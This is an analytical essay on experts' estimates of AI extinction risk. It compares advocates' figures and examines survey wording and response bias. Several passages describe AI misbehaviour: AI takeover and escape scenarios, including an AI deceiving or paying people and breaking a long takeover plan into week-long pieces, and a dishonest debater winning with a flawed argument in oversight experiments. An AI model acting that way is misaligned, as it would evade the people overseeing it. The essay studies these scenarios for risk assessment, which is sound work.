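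The overall risk also depends on whether anyone builds it. Someone who thought death 98% likely if it were built, but gave governments a 40% chance of stopping it from being built, would put the overall risk at 0.6 × 0.98, or about 59%.

### Irving's even odds

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50% and says he isn't claiming precision. He shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about the jump past human ability but doesn't think he knows how it will turn out.

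Irving told 80,000 Hours in an interview that the leading companies have broadly similar plans. They train a model to have a good character, use AI systems to help people check work that is too hard to check unaided, and watch closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work, but he objects that all the evidence comes from systems that are still weaker than people in important ways. He expects a sharp change when systems become stronger than their supervisors.

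Irving has seen good behaviour fail to carry over. Around 2022, he worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a model that had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When his team then trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better, but he doesn't want to rely on it. He and Amodei were already arguing about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei expected that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew.

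Using one AI to check another also has problems. Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which two people argued about the answer to a physics problem before a judge who didn't know it. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither debater could find the mistake in it, even though the honest one could say that something was wrong. Irving says nobody has a good solution to this, and a superintelligent system could presumably produce far more convincing arguments of the same kind.

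Irving's 50% also partly reflects his own uncertainty. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language news story, reports him as saying that a few years ago he could only place the risk between 10% and 90%, and that he later decided the honest thing was to take the middle. This is reasonable, but the result depends on where the range starts. For a range of 1% to 90%, the ordinary average is about 45%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 23%. For Irving's range, both methods give 50%. The important judgement is therefore that the risk is at least 10%, and his arguments about the companies' plans support that minimum much better than they support 50% specifically.

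### The case for about 10%

Advocates near 10% often accept many of the same arguments. According to International Business Times Australia, Hubinger thinks today's chatbots pose a low risk of extinction, and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. For superintelligence to kill everyone by 2036, it has to arrive in time, escape control and leave no survivors. A person who gave these steps probabilities of 70%, 50% and 30% would get 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. That person would think superintelligence will probably arrive within ten years and would have an even chance of escaping control, but would still give a figure close to Hubinger's.

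There are also reasons to lower each probability. According to the Los Angeles Times, optimists think that people usually notice and fix problems before they become disasters, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. That need would protect people at first, but less so as robots improved, and an AI could pay people to help it or deceive them into doing so. The record of averted disasters is also encouraging, although people could only observe a record in which none had ended in human extinction.

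Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who worked with Irving at DeepMind, has offered a more technical reason for being somewhat less worried. Companies mostly train models on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, so the models may never learn that taking over the world is a workable strategy, since it would take much longer. Irving disagreed, telling 80,000 Hours that a system could spend a week writing a plan that takes several years, then carry it out in pieces that each take less than a week. Irving seems right that training on short tasks doesn't guarantee safety, though a system that is bad at long-term planning might still fail to put the pieces together.

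Ord's 10% estimate in *The Precipice* rests partly on his expectation that humanity will take the danger more seriously as it grows. He thought the total risk from all causes would be considerably higher if it didn't. His figure is therefore not directly comparable to Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional one.

Hinton argues more simply that people have never made anything more intelligent than themselves, that he can think of many ways it might get rid of us, and that nobody knows how to work out the odds. This is a good reason to reject a probability of one in a million, but not to choose 10% over 5% or 25%. Axios says a 10% p(doom) inside an AI company may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and points out that hardly anyone would accept such odds from an aeroplane. Even as a rough estimate, 10% is far more risk than people tolerate from other technologies.

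Klainerman calls predictions that AGI will soon kill us all irresponsible, and objects to sweeping forecasts made with unwarranted certainty. His objection has some force against people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, but much less against Hinton and Hubinger, who think humanity will probably survive the next ten years and want people to act in case it doesn't.

### Ten per cent in a decade or in a century

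Hinton and Ord both put the risk of catastrophe at about 10%, but Hinton's estimate covered ten years and Ord's covered a hundred. If Ord's risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be about 1% a decade, a tenth of Hinton's.

Running the calculation forwards is just as awkward. There are about 7.4 decades between September 2026 and the end of 2100. If the risk stayed at 10% in each decade that humanity survived, the total would be

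1 − 0.9⁷·⁴ ≈ 54%.

This is more than twice the safety leaders' median of 25% for roughly the same period. But few advocates think the risk will stay constant. Most expect it to be highest around the time superintelligence arrives, after which humanity will have either lost control or found a way to keep it. Their total risk by 2100 therefore depends on how likely they think superintelligence is to arrive early.

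Two people can agree that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years and still disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is. Suppose both think that all the danger comes when superintelligence arrives. If one thinks it is 80% likely to arrive within ten years, she must put the chance that it kills everyone if it arrives at 12.5%. If the other thinks it is only 20% likely to arrive by then, he must put that chance at 50%, four times as high. Their estimates of the total risk by 2100 can also differ. If later arrivals are equally dangerous and she is 98% sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2100, her total is about 12%. If he thinks arrival by 2100 is 80% likely, his total is 40%.

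Irving expects superintelligence in two to three years, according to his interviewer, Tom Reed, although Irving allows that it could take 10 or 20. On that timeline, most of the risk in his 50% estimate should fall within the next couple of decades, so his estimate is much higher than Hinton's even after allowing for the different periods they cover.

### Takeover without extinction

Shlegeris's 35% is more than three times Hubinger's estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable because Shlegeris's is for AI taking control, which some people might survive. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt expects that if AI took control, about half of the people then alive would die, on average across the possible outcomes. He puts the chance that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction within 300 years at around 25%. Shlegeris says he mostly agrees.

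Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance (0.35 × 0.25) of a takeover in the next ten years that eventually leads to extinction. That is slightly below Hubinger's figure, and it includes extinctions that would come long after his ten-year period. The same estimates imply an expected death toll of 17.5% of people now alive (0.35 × 0.5) from a takeover in the next ten years.

The argument that people might survive a takeover is mostly that an AI controlling the world's resources could keep humanity alive with a very small share of them, so even a slight preference for doing so might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a specific preference is unlikely to arise by accident, and that an AI that cared about something resembling people might prefer a version of them that suited it better. If they are right, takeover and extinction are almost the same event, and Shlegeris's 35% estimate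 for takeover is directly comparable to the others' estimates of extinction.

For a survey that counts permanent disempowerment, this dispute matters much less, because a permanent takeover would qualify either way.

### Advocates above and near the researchers' median

The median researcher in the late-2024 ESPAI round gave a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline. Among the advocates, Ord comes closest to this in both the number and the kind of event, although his estimate covers only a century. Hinton and Hubinger gave similar numbers, but for literal extinction within ten years.

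Irving, Shlegeris and Christiano are clearly above the median, whether one uses Christiano's 46% or his 22% for takeover. Both figures in circulation for Bengio are also above it, and so is Amodei's 25% if "really, really badly" means something as bad as permanent disempowerment. Yudkowsky and Soares are far above it unless they think governments will very probably stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

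Estimates from advocates and researchers overlap. An advocate whose estimate is above the median can still be within the range of opinion among researchers, since 26% of the survey's respondents gave at least 25%. A quarter of the safety leaders polled in 2026 gave 14% or less, even though their question covered extinction from any cause, not only AI.

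## How question wording changes the answers

Researchers and risk advocates have mostly answered different questions, so part of any gap between their numbers may come from the wording. AI Impacts measures wording effects by randomly assigning ESPAI respondents to different versions of a question, so a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording. There is no such test for the advocates, who usually choose their own wording, but the ESPAI results give an idea of how far wording can move an estimate.

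### A year or a probability

In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly split respondents into two halves. One half estimated the years by which a milestone would have set probabilities of being reached (the fixed-probabilities framing), and the other half estimated the probability of reaching it within set numbers of years (the fixed-years framing). Each person kept the same framing throughout the survey to avoid confusion.

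The fixed-years group usually saw 10, 20 and 50 years, but saw 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. The paper's main text gives the usual set, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a page on the AI Impacts wiki, gives the HLMI set. According to a footnote in the paper, an earlier round had used 40 years for HLMI by mistake, and AI Impacts kept the 40 so that the rounds would stay comparable.

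The two framings gave very different dates. The fixed-probabilities group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040, after 17 years, while the fixed-years group's reached it in 2057, after 34 years.

The same gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. In Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group expected HLMI to become 50% likely after 20 years. In the fixed-years group, the median answer was a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. The wording also affected forecasts of when machines could do a retail salesperson's job. With fixed years, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. With fixed probabilities, about 85% of respondents expected the chance to reach 50% by then or earlier.

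The reason is unclear. People asked to name a year may start by imagining that the machines will exist, while people asked for a probability for the next ten years may think first of what could go wrong. Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines two dates 17 years apart.

The framing can't explain why the 2023 forecasts were earlier than the 2022 ones, though. AI Impacts used both framings in both years, and even the fixed-years group's 34-year wait in 2023 was shorter than the 37-year wait in the combined 2022 forecast.

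### Tasks or occupations

The forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour were even further apart, by 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in late 2024. AI Impacts asks different people each question, so no respondent has to reconcile the two forecasts.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. One is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. In the 2023 survey, the forecast probability by 2051 was only 20% for full automation but above 50% for HLMI. For the assumption alone to explain that gap, researchers would have to be very pessimistic about science, expecting disruption to prevent full automation in at least 60% of the cases in which HLMI would otherwise have arrived by then.

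Another possible cause is the questions that respondents answer first. Those who get the occupations question first estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation that they think will be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were jobs in computing and mathematics, so many respondents seem to have thought of work like their own. They therefore have a hard case in mind when they reach the question about all occupations. People who get the HLMI question aren't asked about specific occupations first, and "every task" may bring to mind mostly tasks that AI already does fairly well.

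Respondents may also read the questions differently from how AI Impacts meant them. Grace and colleagues tested the questions on people and think that some respondents may include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Others may take "full automation" to mean that employers have replaced their workers, although they are told to consider only feasibility.

How much to trust the later date depends on which explanation is right. It deserves more trust if thinking of a hard case makes people more realistic, but it answers a different question if respondents are estimating how soon employers will adopt the machines. AI Impacts could test this by asking about occupations without the warm-up questions, or by adding the assumption about disruption. Until somebody does, the data don't justify quoting either date alone.

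Most people quote the date for tasks, which is earlier than the one for occupations. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six of them gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

### Four questions about extinction

Besides dividing 100% among the five long-run effects of HLMI, every ESPAI respondent gets one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, which AI Impacts assigns at random. These were the results in 2023:

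| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Any disaster caused by people losing control of AI is also a disaster caused by advances in AI, so loss of control can't be the more likely of the two. Yet respondents gave it higher estimates. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the means differ by 3.2 points, more than two and a half times the standard error of the difference, and the 2022 results differed in the same direction.

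Psychologists know this pattern well. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to a Californian earthquake that causes a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. A specific cause makes an event easier to picture. The wording about control may likewise have reminded researchers of a route to disaster that "future AI advances" doesn't bring to mind. If so, some of them overlooked that route when they answered the general question, and their 5% was lower than their own beliefs implied. Alternatively, the wording about control may have made disaster feel more likely than they had reason to believe. Risk advocates usually tell a detailed story about loss of control, so the same doubt applies to their estimates and to those of people they persuade.

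The answers with a time limit look more sensible. The mean for the next 100 years was 1.8 percentage points lower than the mean without a limit, and the medians were the same. A person who gives extinction an 8% chance within a century has to give it at least 8% overall, but different people answered the two questions, so the results didn't have to come out in this order.

Suppose four researchers would put the risk within 100 years at 1%, 3%, 8% and 25%, and the risk with no time limit at 2%, 4%, 10% and 30%. Each of them is consistent, but if the two least worried get the question with no time limit and the other two get the 100-year question, the means are 3% and 16.5%. With hundreds of people in each group, chance can't produce a reversal that large, but it can easily hide or reverse a difference of a point or two. The observed difference of 1.8 points is less than twice its standard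 error, so it's weak evidence that researchers put any of the risk more than a century away.

The five-outcome question gave a much lower mean. Different respondents can't explain this gap, because nearly everybody answered both this question and one of the extinction questions. One reason may be that respondents could also classify bad futures as "on balance bad", which they gave an average of 18%. Someone who expects humanity to lose power but live comfortably might well have put that future in this category.

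Another reason may be that people who have no idea split the probability equally among the possible outcomes. They may give 50% to a single event, since it either happens or it doesn't, but only 20% to each of five outcomes. A minority who answered like this would raise the mean on the extinction questions but hardly affect the median, which is roughly what the table shows.

None of the wordings isolates the probability of literal extinction. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover every outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that the share for literal extinction may be low, because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in open comments. She adds that extinction and disempowerment may have quite different causes, so shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading.

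### Percentages or "1 in X"

Karger and colleagues reported by far the largest wording effect in 2023, in an experiment published with their forecasting tournament. They asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI. Some first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

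If AI researchers reacted in the same way, we could learn almost nothing from their answers of 5% or 10%. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some degree, though they expect researchers' training with numbers to reduce it.

In the FAQ, Grace argues that people who say 5% don't actually mean something tiny. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and she asks what 50% would mean if 5% meant less than 1%. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are better.

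Her last argument is that people who think more about AI risk should already have come across other rare events to compare it with. If such comparisons lowered people's estimates, those who had thought a lot about the subject would give lower numbers than the rest. In 2023 their median answer on the extinction questions was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. But people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject, as Grace and colleagues say themselves, and this weakens the argument.

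Grace seems right that respondents aren't just rounding up. But a worse problem is that many people may have no settled belief about the risk until somebody asks. An empty box for a percentage suggests an answer between 1 and 99, while an example about lightning suggests odds of one in thousands or millions. Either could shape people's answers without their misreporting a number they already had in mind. The experiment also changed the examples and the answer format at the same time, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

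People who are used to small probabilities can give very low answers as percentages. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%. The next ESPAI could easily test whether AI researchers have firm beliefs of this kind by giving a random part of its sample the version with lightning.

### Naming a worry without a prompt

Every ESPAI question about extinction raises the idea for the respondent. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues used an open question that didn't mention extinction. In the summer of 2024, they surveyed 4,260 people who had written papers on AI and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 answers in the respondents' own words and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

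Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%, slightly behind hype. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

This result is compatible with a median estimate of 5% or 10%, though the numbers look very different. If 100 researchers all thought that AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction, but 97 of them were more worried about something already happening, such as fake news, then only 3% would name existential risk as their main worry and the median probability would still be 10%. It is also possible that everyone who named existential risk thinks it only 1% likely, but worries about it most because so much is at stake.

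The 3.4% also depends on how the team defined its categories. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, and 1.0% were about disempowerment. Together the three make up at most 8.4%, which would be close to the top of the list. A fear that terrorists will use AI to make a virus would presumably be counted as malicious use, although it could be a fear of extinction. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". She still thinks that fears about existential risk and control are a small part of the picture, which is true however the answers are counted.

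O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The answers show that most researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction, but they are weaker evidence of what researchers expect from the technology, since 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. (O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define AGI.) Those who agreed were about five times as likely as those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their worry.

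They also criticise ESPAI for asking experts to put a probability on extinction, which they say leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. That would be a fair complaint if the survey covered nothing else, but ESPAI also asks about eleven other concerns. Open questions have limits too. They show what comes to mind first but not how likely people think it is, so finding out whether researchers see a serious chance of catastrophe would still require asking them directly.

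### How bad a catastrophe has to be

The share of experts who expect a "catastrophe" depends heavily on what counts as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each kind of risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause in the next five years.

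The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments did nothing new to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm, the highest level, began at a million deaths, US$100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy. They put the chance for false or misleading information at 12.8%. These answers must mostly concern disasters much smaller than human extinction, since hardly anyone thinks misinformation has a one in eight chance of wiping out humanity by 2030.

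Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some of the harms on their list already cost more than that each year. With the lower figure, an expert could have called a risk catastrophic without expecting anything to get worse.

The Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe is far lower than the one in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. The tournament's medians for 2030 were far lower than the Delphi figures, at 0.35% or less, but the threshold can't account for all of that difference. The Delphi figures are means, the panel answered three years later, and its members rated only the risks in which they specialised, which may be the ones that worry them most.

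The tournament itself provides a cleaner comparison, because the same groups estimated two levels of harm. The AI experts' median probability for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 was four times their median for extinction. The superforecasters' was nearly six times their median for extinction.

The Delphi panel's headline result, that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic, is also easy to misread. The risk categories overlap, and a single event, such as an attack with a weapon designed by AI, could count under several of them. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities as if the risks were independent. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

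### How many answers become one date

Even when everyone answers the same question, the result depends on how analysts combine the answers. AI Impacts averages the curves fitted to the answers year by year, so the combined forecast can reach 50% much earlier than one might expect.

Take two people whose curves are exponential, the simplest kind of gamma curve. One thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, and the other gives it a 50% chance within 90 years. Their average probability that it arrives within *t* years is

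P(*t*) = 1 − ½ × (2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/90)).

The average of the two forecasts reaches 50% after about 25 years, not after 50, the midpoint between 10 and 90. By then the first person is 82% sure that HLMI has arrived and the second is 18% sure. The first person has most of the influence on the early part of the curve, because her probability rises quickly while his has barely moved. Later, his forecast has most of the influence. She is 90% sure after 33 years, but the average takes about 209 years to reach 90% because his probability rises so slowly.

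Neither 25 nor 50 years is the right answer, since the two people disagree and nothing in the arithmetic can settle who is right.

Adamczewski tried several other methods on the 2023 answers, first replacing the gamma curves. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points, and some of the fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three points exactly. Surprisingly, this barely changed the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were good enough.

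The averaging method matters much more. Adamczewski takes the median of the curves instead of the mean, so the combined forecast for each year is the middle respondent's probability. He also pools the answers about tasks and occupations, giving each equal weight.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
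| Occupations only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The year 2843 shows how people who think something will never happen affect a mean. If a quarter of respondents say "never", the mean probability can't rise above 75%, however sure everyone else is. The median doesn't depend on how late the latest answers are, and it reaches 100% as soon as the middle respondent is certain. It therefore gives a narrower range, which makes the group look more confident even though the answers are the same.

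Adamczewski chose the median mostly for convenience and has very little confidence that it is the better choice. He is moderately confident about pooling the answers about tasks and occupations, because he considers them two descriptions of the same event and thinks readers who get two dates will pick the one they like. These are good reasons if the descriptions are equivalent, but if some respondents took full automation to mean adoption, 2073 combines forecasts of two different events and doesn't estimate when either will happen.

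Of his changes, he is surest about showing how much respondents disagree. On his curves, a quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For occupations alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average of 50% would be far from almost everyone's answer.

### Which gaps wording could explain

Wording could explain all of the nine-year gap between the safety leaders' median date for AGI and the researchers' latest date for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can move a forecast by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, and these two forecasts also use different definitions.

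The leaders also named the year in which AGI would be 50% likely, the framing that produces earlier dates. The closest match in ESPAI is the fixed-probabilities group's raw median of 20 years from 2023, or 2043. That is four years earlier than the published 2047, with no change in anyone's opinion. The same comparison for the late-2024 round would require its raw answers. The wording could also be hiding a disagreement, since nobody knows what the leaders would have said about HLMI.

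Wording explains less of the variation in estimates of catastrophic risk. Across the ESPAI questions, the median ranged from 5% to 10% and the mean from 9% to 19.4%, so changing the wording changed the result by a factor of about two. That is enough to account for the differences between the median researcher and advocates such as Ord, and perhaps much of the gap between the median researcher and the safety leaders' 25%, which includes disasters unrelated to AI. It isn't enough to explain the gap between 10% and Irving's 50%, let alone estimates near certainty.

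Answers to the same question also vary far more than average answers to differently worded questions. In 2023, answers to the three extinction questions had standard deviations of 22 to 26 percentage points, while their means were only five points apart. By those figures, wording accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the answers. The safety leaders' answers to a single question ranged from 5% to 95%, and in the tournament, one group's median was eight times the other's for the same definition of extinction.

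Estimates far below the median are harder to judge. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% is at least a thousand times lower than the median researcher's 10%, but the experiment with lightning moved people's answers by much more than that. If researchers are as suggestible as the college graduates, some of those who now say 5% might give an answer close to his. None of the ESPAI wordings brought the typical researcher's answer anywhere near 95%, so there is no comparable result in the other direction.

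Sarma and colleagues also find that people still disagree a lot even when they share the same definitions and information. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates and risk.

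## Who answers surveys and who speaks out

Question wording doesn't explain most of the disagreement about catastrophe, but selection may explain some of it. Most of the researchers AI Impacts invites never answer its survey, ESPAI, and risk advocates become known because they choose to speak. The usual criticism of ESPAI is that worried researchers are more likely to answer. If so, the typical researcher puts the risk below the survey's median, and the gap between researchers and advocates is wider than it looks. Selection among advocates could instead exaggerate the disagreement, because the people who speak out could have a high average estimate even if most people who know the subject are much less worried.

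### How much a low response rate could hide

ESPAI's response rate was 15% in 2023 and about 10% in late 2024. The later figure includes dead addresses, and the 2023 rate was 14% when counted the same way. O'Donovan and colleagues' open-question survey had a 4% response rate, according to AI Impacts.

Such rates are normal for long mailing lists. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. The analysis suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a survey with a normal response rate can still have non-response bias, which arises when people who decline to answer hold different views from those who do. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for a response rate above 60%.

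In 2023, 47% of respondents who got the general extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%. Because 15% of the researchers invited answered the survey, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7%, if no non-respondent would give a probability that high, to 92%, if all of them would. To narrow this range, we need to know roughly how much people's opinions affect whether they answer.

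Suppose worried researchers are *r* times as likely to answer as the others. If they make up a share *s* of the respondents, their share of everyone invited is

*s* / [*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)].

In the discussion under Grace's post, Paul Christiano worked through an example in which 40% of respondents gave at least 10%. If *r* were 3, the true share would be about 18%. He thought a ratio of 3 or even 2 was implausible for a survey presented as being about progress in AI. He expected a ratio nearer 1.5 in either direction, which would make the true share 31% or 50%. He based this judgement on how much response rates differed between groups such as academics and company researchers. Nobody has measured the ratio for opinions about risk.

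Even a ratio of 1.5 would change the headline result. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. By the formula, if *r* is above about 1.4, fewer than half of everyone invited would hold that view, and the median would be below 5%. The survey results don't rule out a median of 2% or 3%, though a typical researcher would then still be far more worried than LeCun.

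### Dietterich's refusal

Some researchers do decline because of their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, turned down the 2023 survey after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of them reflected the views of people who expect doom. He also objected that some required respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and that almost any answer to such questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He would rather fund careful studies of each risk, since he doubts that most respondents analyse the risks before answering.

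His objection to the assumption applies to the question that asks respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes. Respondents gave higher answers to the separate extinction questions, which don't include the assumption, so it doesn't seem to have inflated the results. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

Dietterich's refusal is better evidence of bias than his criticism of the questions, because it removed a sceptic from the sample. But other critics did answer, including Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam. He later regretted it because he felt the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored the invitation because she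 generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate wouldn't fix that, because people who publish only at those conferences aren't invited.

In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could say why. Only 12 used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they expected such research to lead to campaigns to slow AI and to more attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems, and they wanted to prevent that. Based on this informal poll, AI Impacts says opinions might explain something like 10% of refusals, though it thinks the real share is probably lower.

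If 10% of the 2023 non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, they would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If they all put the risk below 5%, and the other non-respondents thought like the people who answered, the median for the whole group would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which was still 5%. On the five-outcome question, about 16% of non-respondents would have had to boycott the survey to pull the median below 5%. Two in twelve is 17%, but a sample of twelve is far too small to distinguish that from 10%.

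### Grace's evidence against a flood of worried respondents

Katja Grace replies that views on extinction couldn't have led most people to answer, since the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also offered money, which should attract people with no particular interest in the topic. In a 2023 pilot, researchers offered $50 answered substantially more often than those offered nothing. Grace says an earlier offer of $100 didn't raise the response rate and may have lowered it.

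The invitation wasn't completely neutral, however. It named some of the organisers and their affiliations, and linked to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of press coverage. In 2022, Grace tried several combinations of logos, including the logo of Yudkowsky's institute, and they all got similar response rates, although she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

She also points out that about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so hardly anyone can have left in protest at the extinction questions. Another 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. This argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished, according to Grace and colleagues.

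Her best evidence comes from people who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "very little" (for example, they couldn't remember thinking about it) or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times) gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. Such people are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were alarmed. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, which is a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.

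(A table in the preprint by Grace and colleagues shows 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject putting more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome. That can't be right, since the next table gives the same group a median of 5%.)

This shows that enthusiasts for AI safety didn't produce the 5% median, but it doesn't account for sceptics who never answered. A researcher who thought carefully about extinction, decided the idea was nonsense and deleted the email is missing from both the full sample and the group who had hardly thought about it. The phrase "the future of AI progress" may also have appealed more to people who expect a lot of progress. That would make the forecast dates too early, and the question about past thought would not reveal it.

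Christiano thinks the lack of thought is itself a bigger problem for interpreting the survey than who answered.

AI Impacts suggests it could pay some people much more than $50 and see how the results change. A cheaper check would be to compare people who answered the first email with those who answered only after the last of several reminders, since late respondents are probably more like non-respondents.

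### Which researchers are missing

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. They found that some groups were less likely to respond than others.

| Group | Approximate participation relative to other researchers | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% | Same median for extinction as academics (5%) |
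| Women | 66% | Less extreme outcomes expected, both good and bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | No significant difference in HLMI dates by citation count |
| People in Asia | 84% | Earlier HLMI, and a median of 10% for extinction |

(The answers in the last row are from people who took their first degree in Asia, who aren't exactly the same people as those working there now.)

Most of these differences can't have distorted the overall results much. Women are about a tenth of the field. If they made up 7% of respondents and their mean risk estimate were ten points lower than men's, weighting them at a tenth would lower the overall mean by 0.3 points. More responses from Asia would raise the risk estimate and make the HLMI date earlier, the opposite of what the survey's critics suspect. Mitchell guessed that junior people answer more often, and the citation counts support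 her, but seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was.

The comparison covers only traits that someone can look up, so respondents and non-respondents could match on gender, region and citations and still hold different opinions about AI.

Grace and colleagues also treat industry as one group, so a researcher at a bank counts the same as one at OpenAI or Anthropic. Staff at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably under-represented, because industry researchers answer less often and AI Impacts can't invite anyone who no longer publishes at the six venues. It is unclear how including more of them would change the estimate. It might rise if Samuel Marks is right that senior staff at Anthropic are the most concerned, but Anthropic attracts people who worry about safety and other companies may not.

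Even with a full response rate, a survey of AI researchers would cover only people who chose to work on AI. One commenter on Grace's post noted that this selects for people who think AI is promising. Someone who believed the technology would probably kill everyone might well have chosen another career or gone to work on safety.

### How speaking out raises the average

People often join safety work because they already think the risk is high. Those who look into the question and conclude that the danger is negligible usually go back to what they were doing before, and nobody asks them to estimate the risk.

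If 90 of 100 researchers put the risk at 5% and the other 10 put it at 60%, their mean estimate is 10.5%. If three researchers with the lower estimate and five with the higher one speak in public, the mean among those eight is about 39%, even though nobody has exaggerated or changed their mind.

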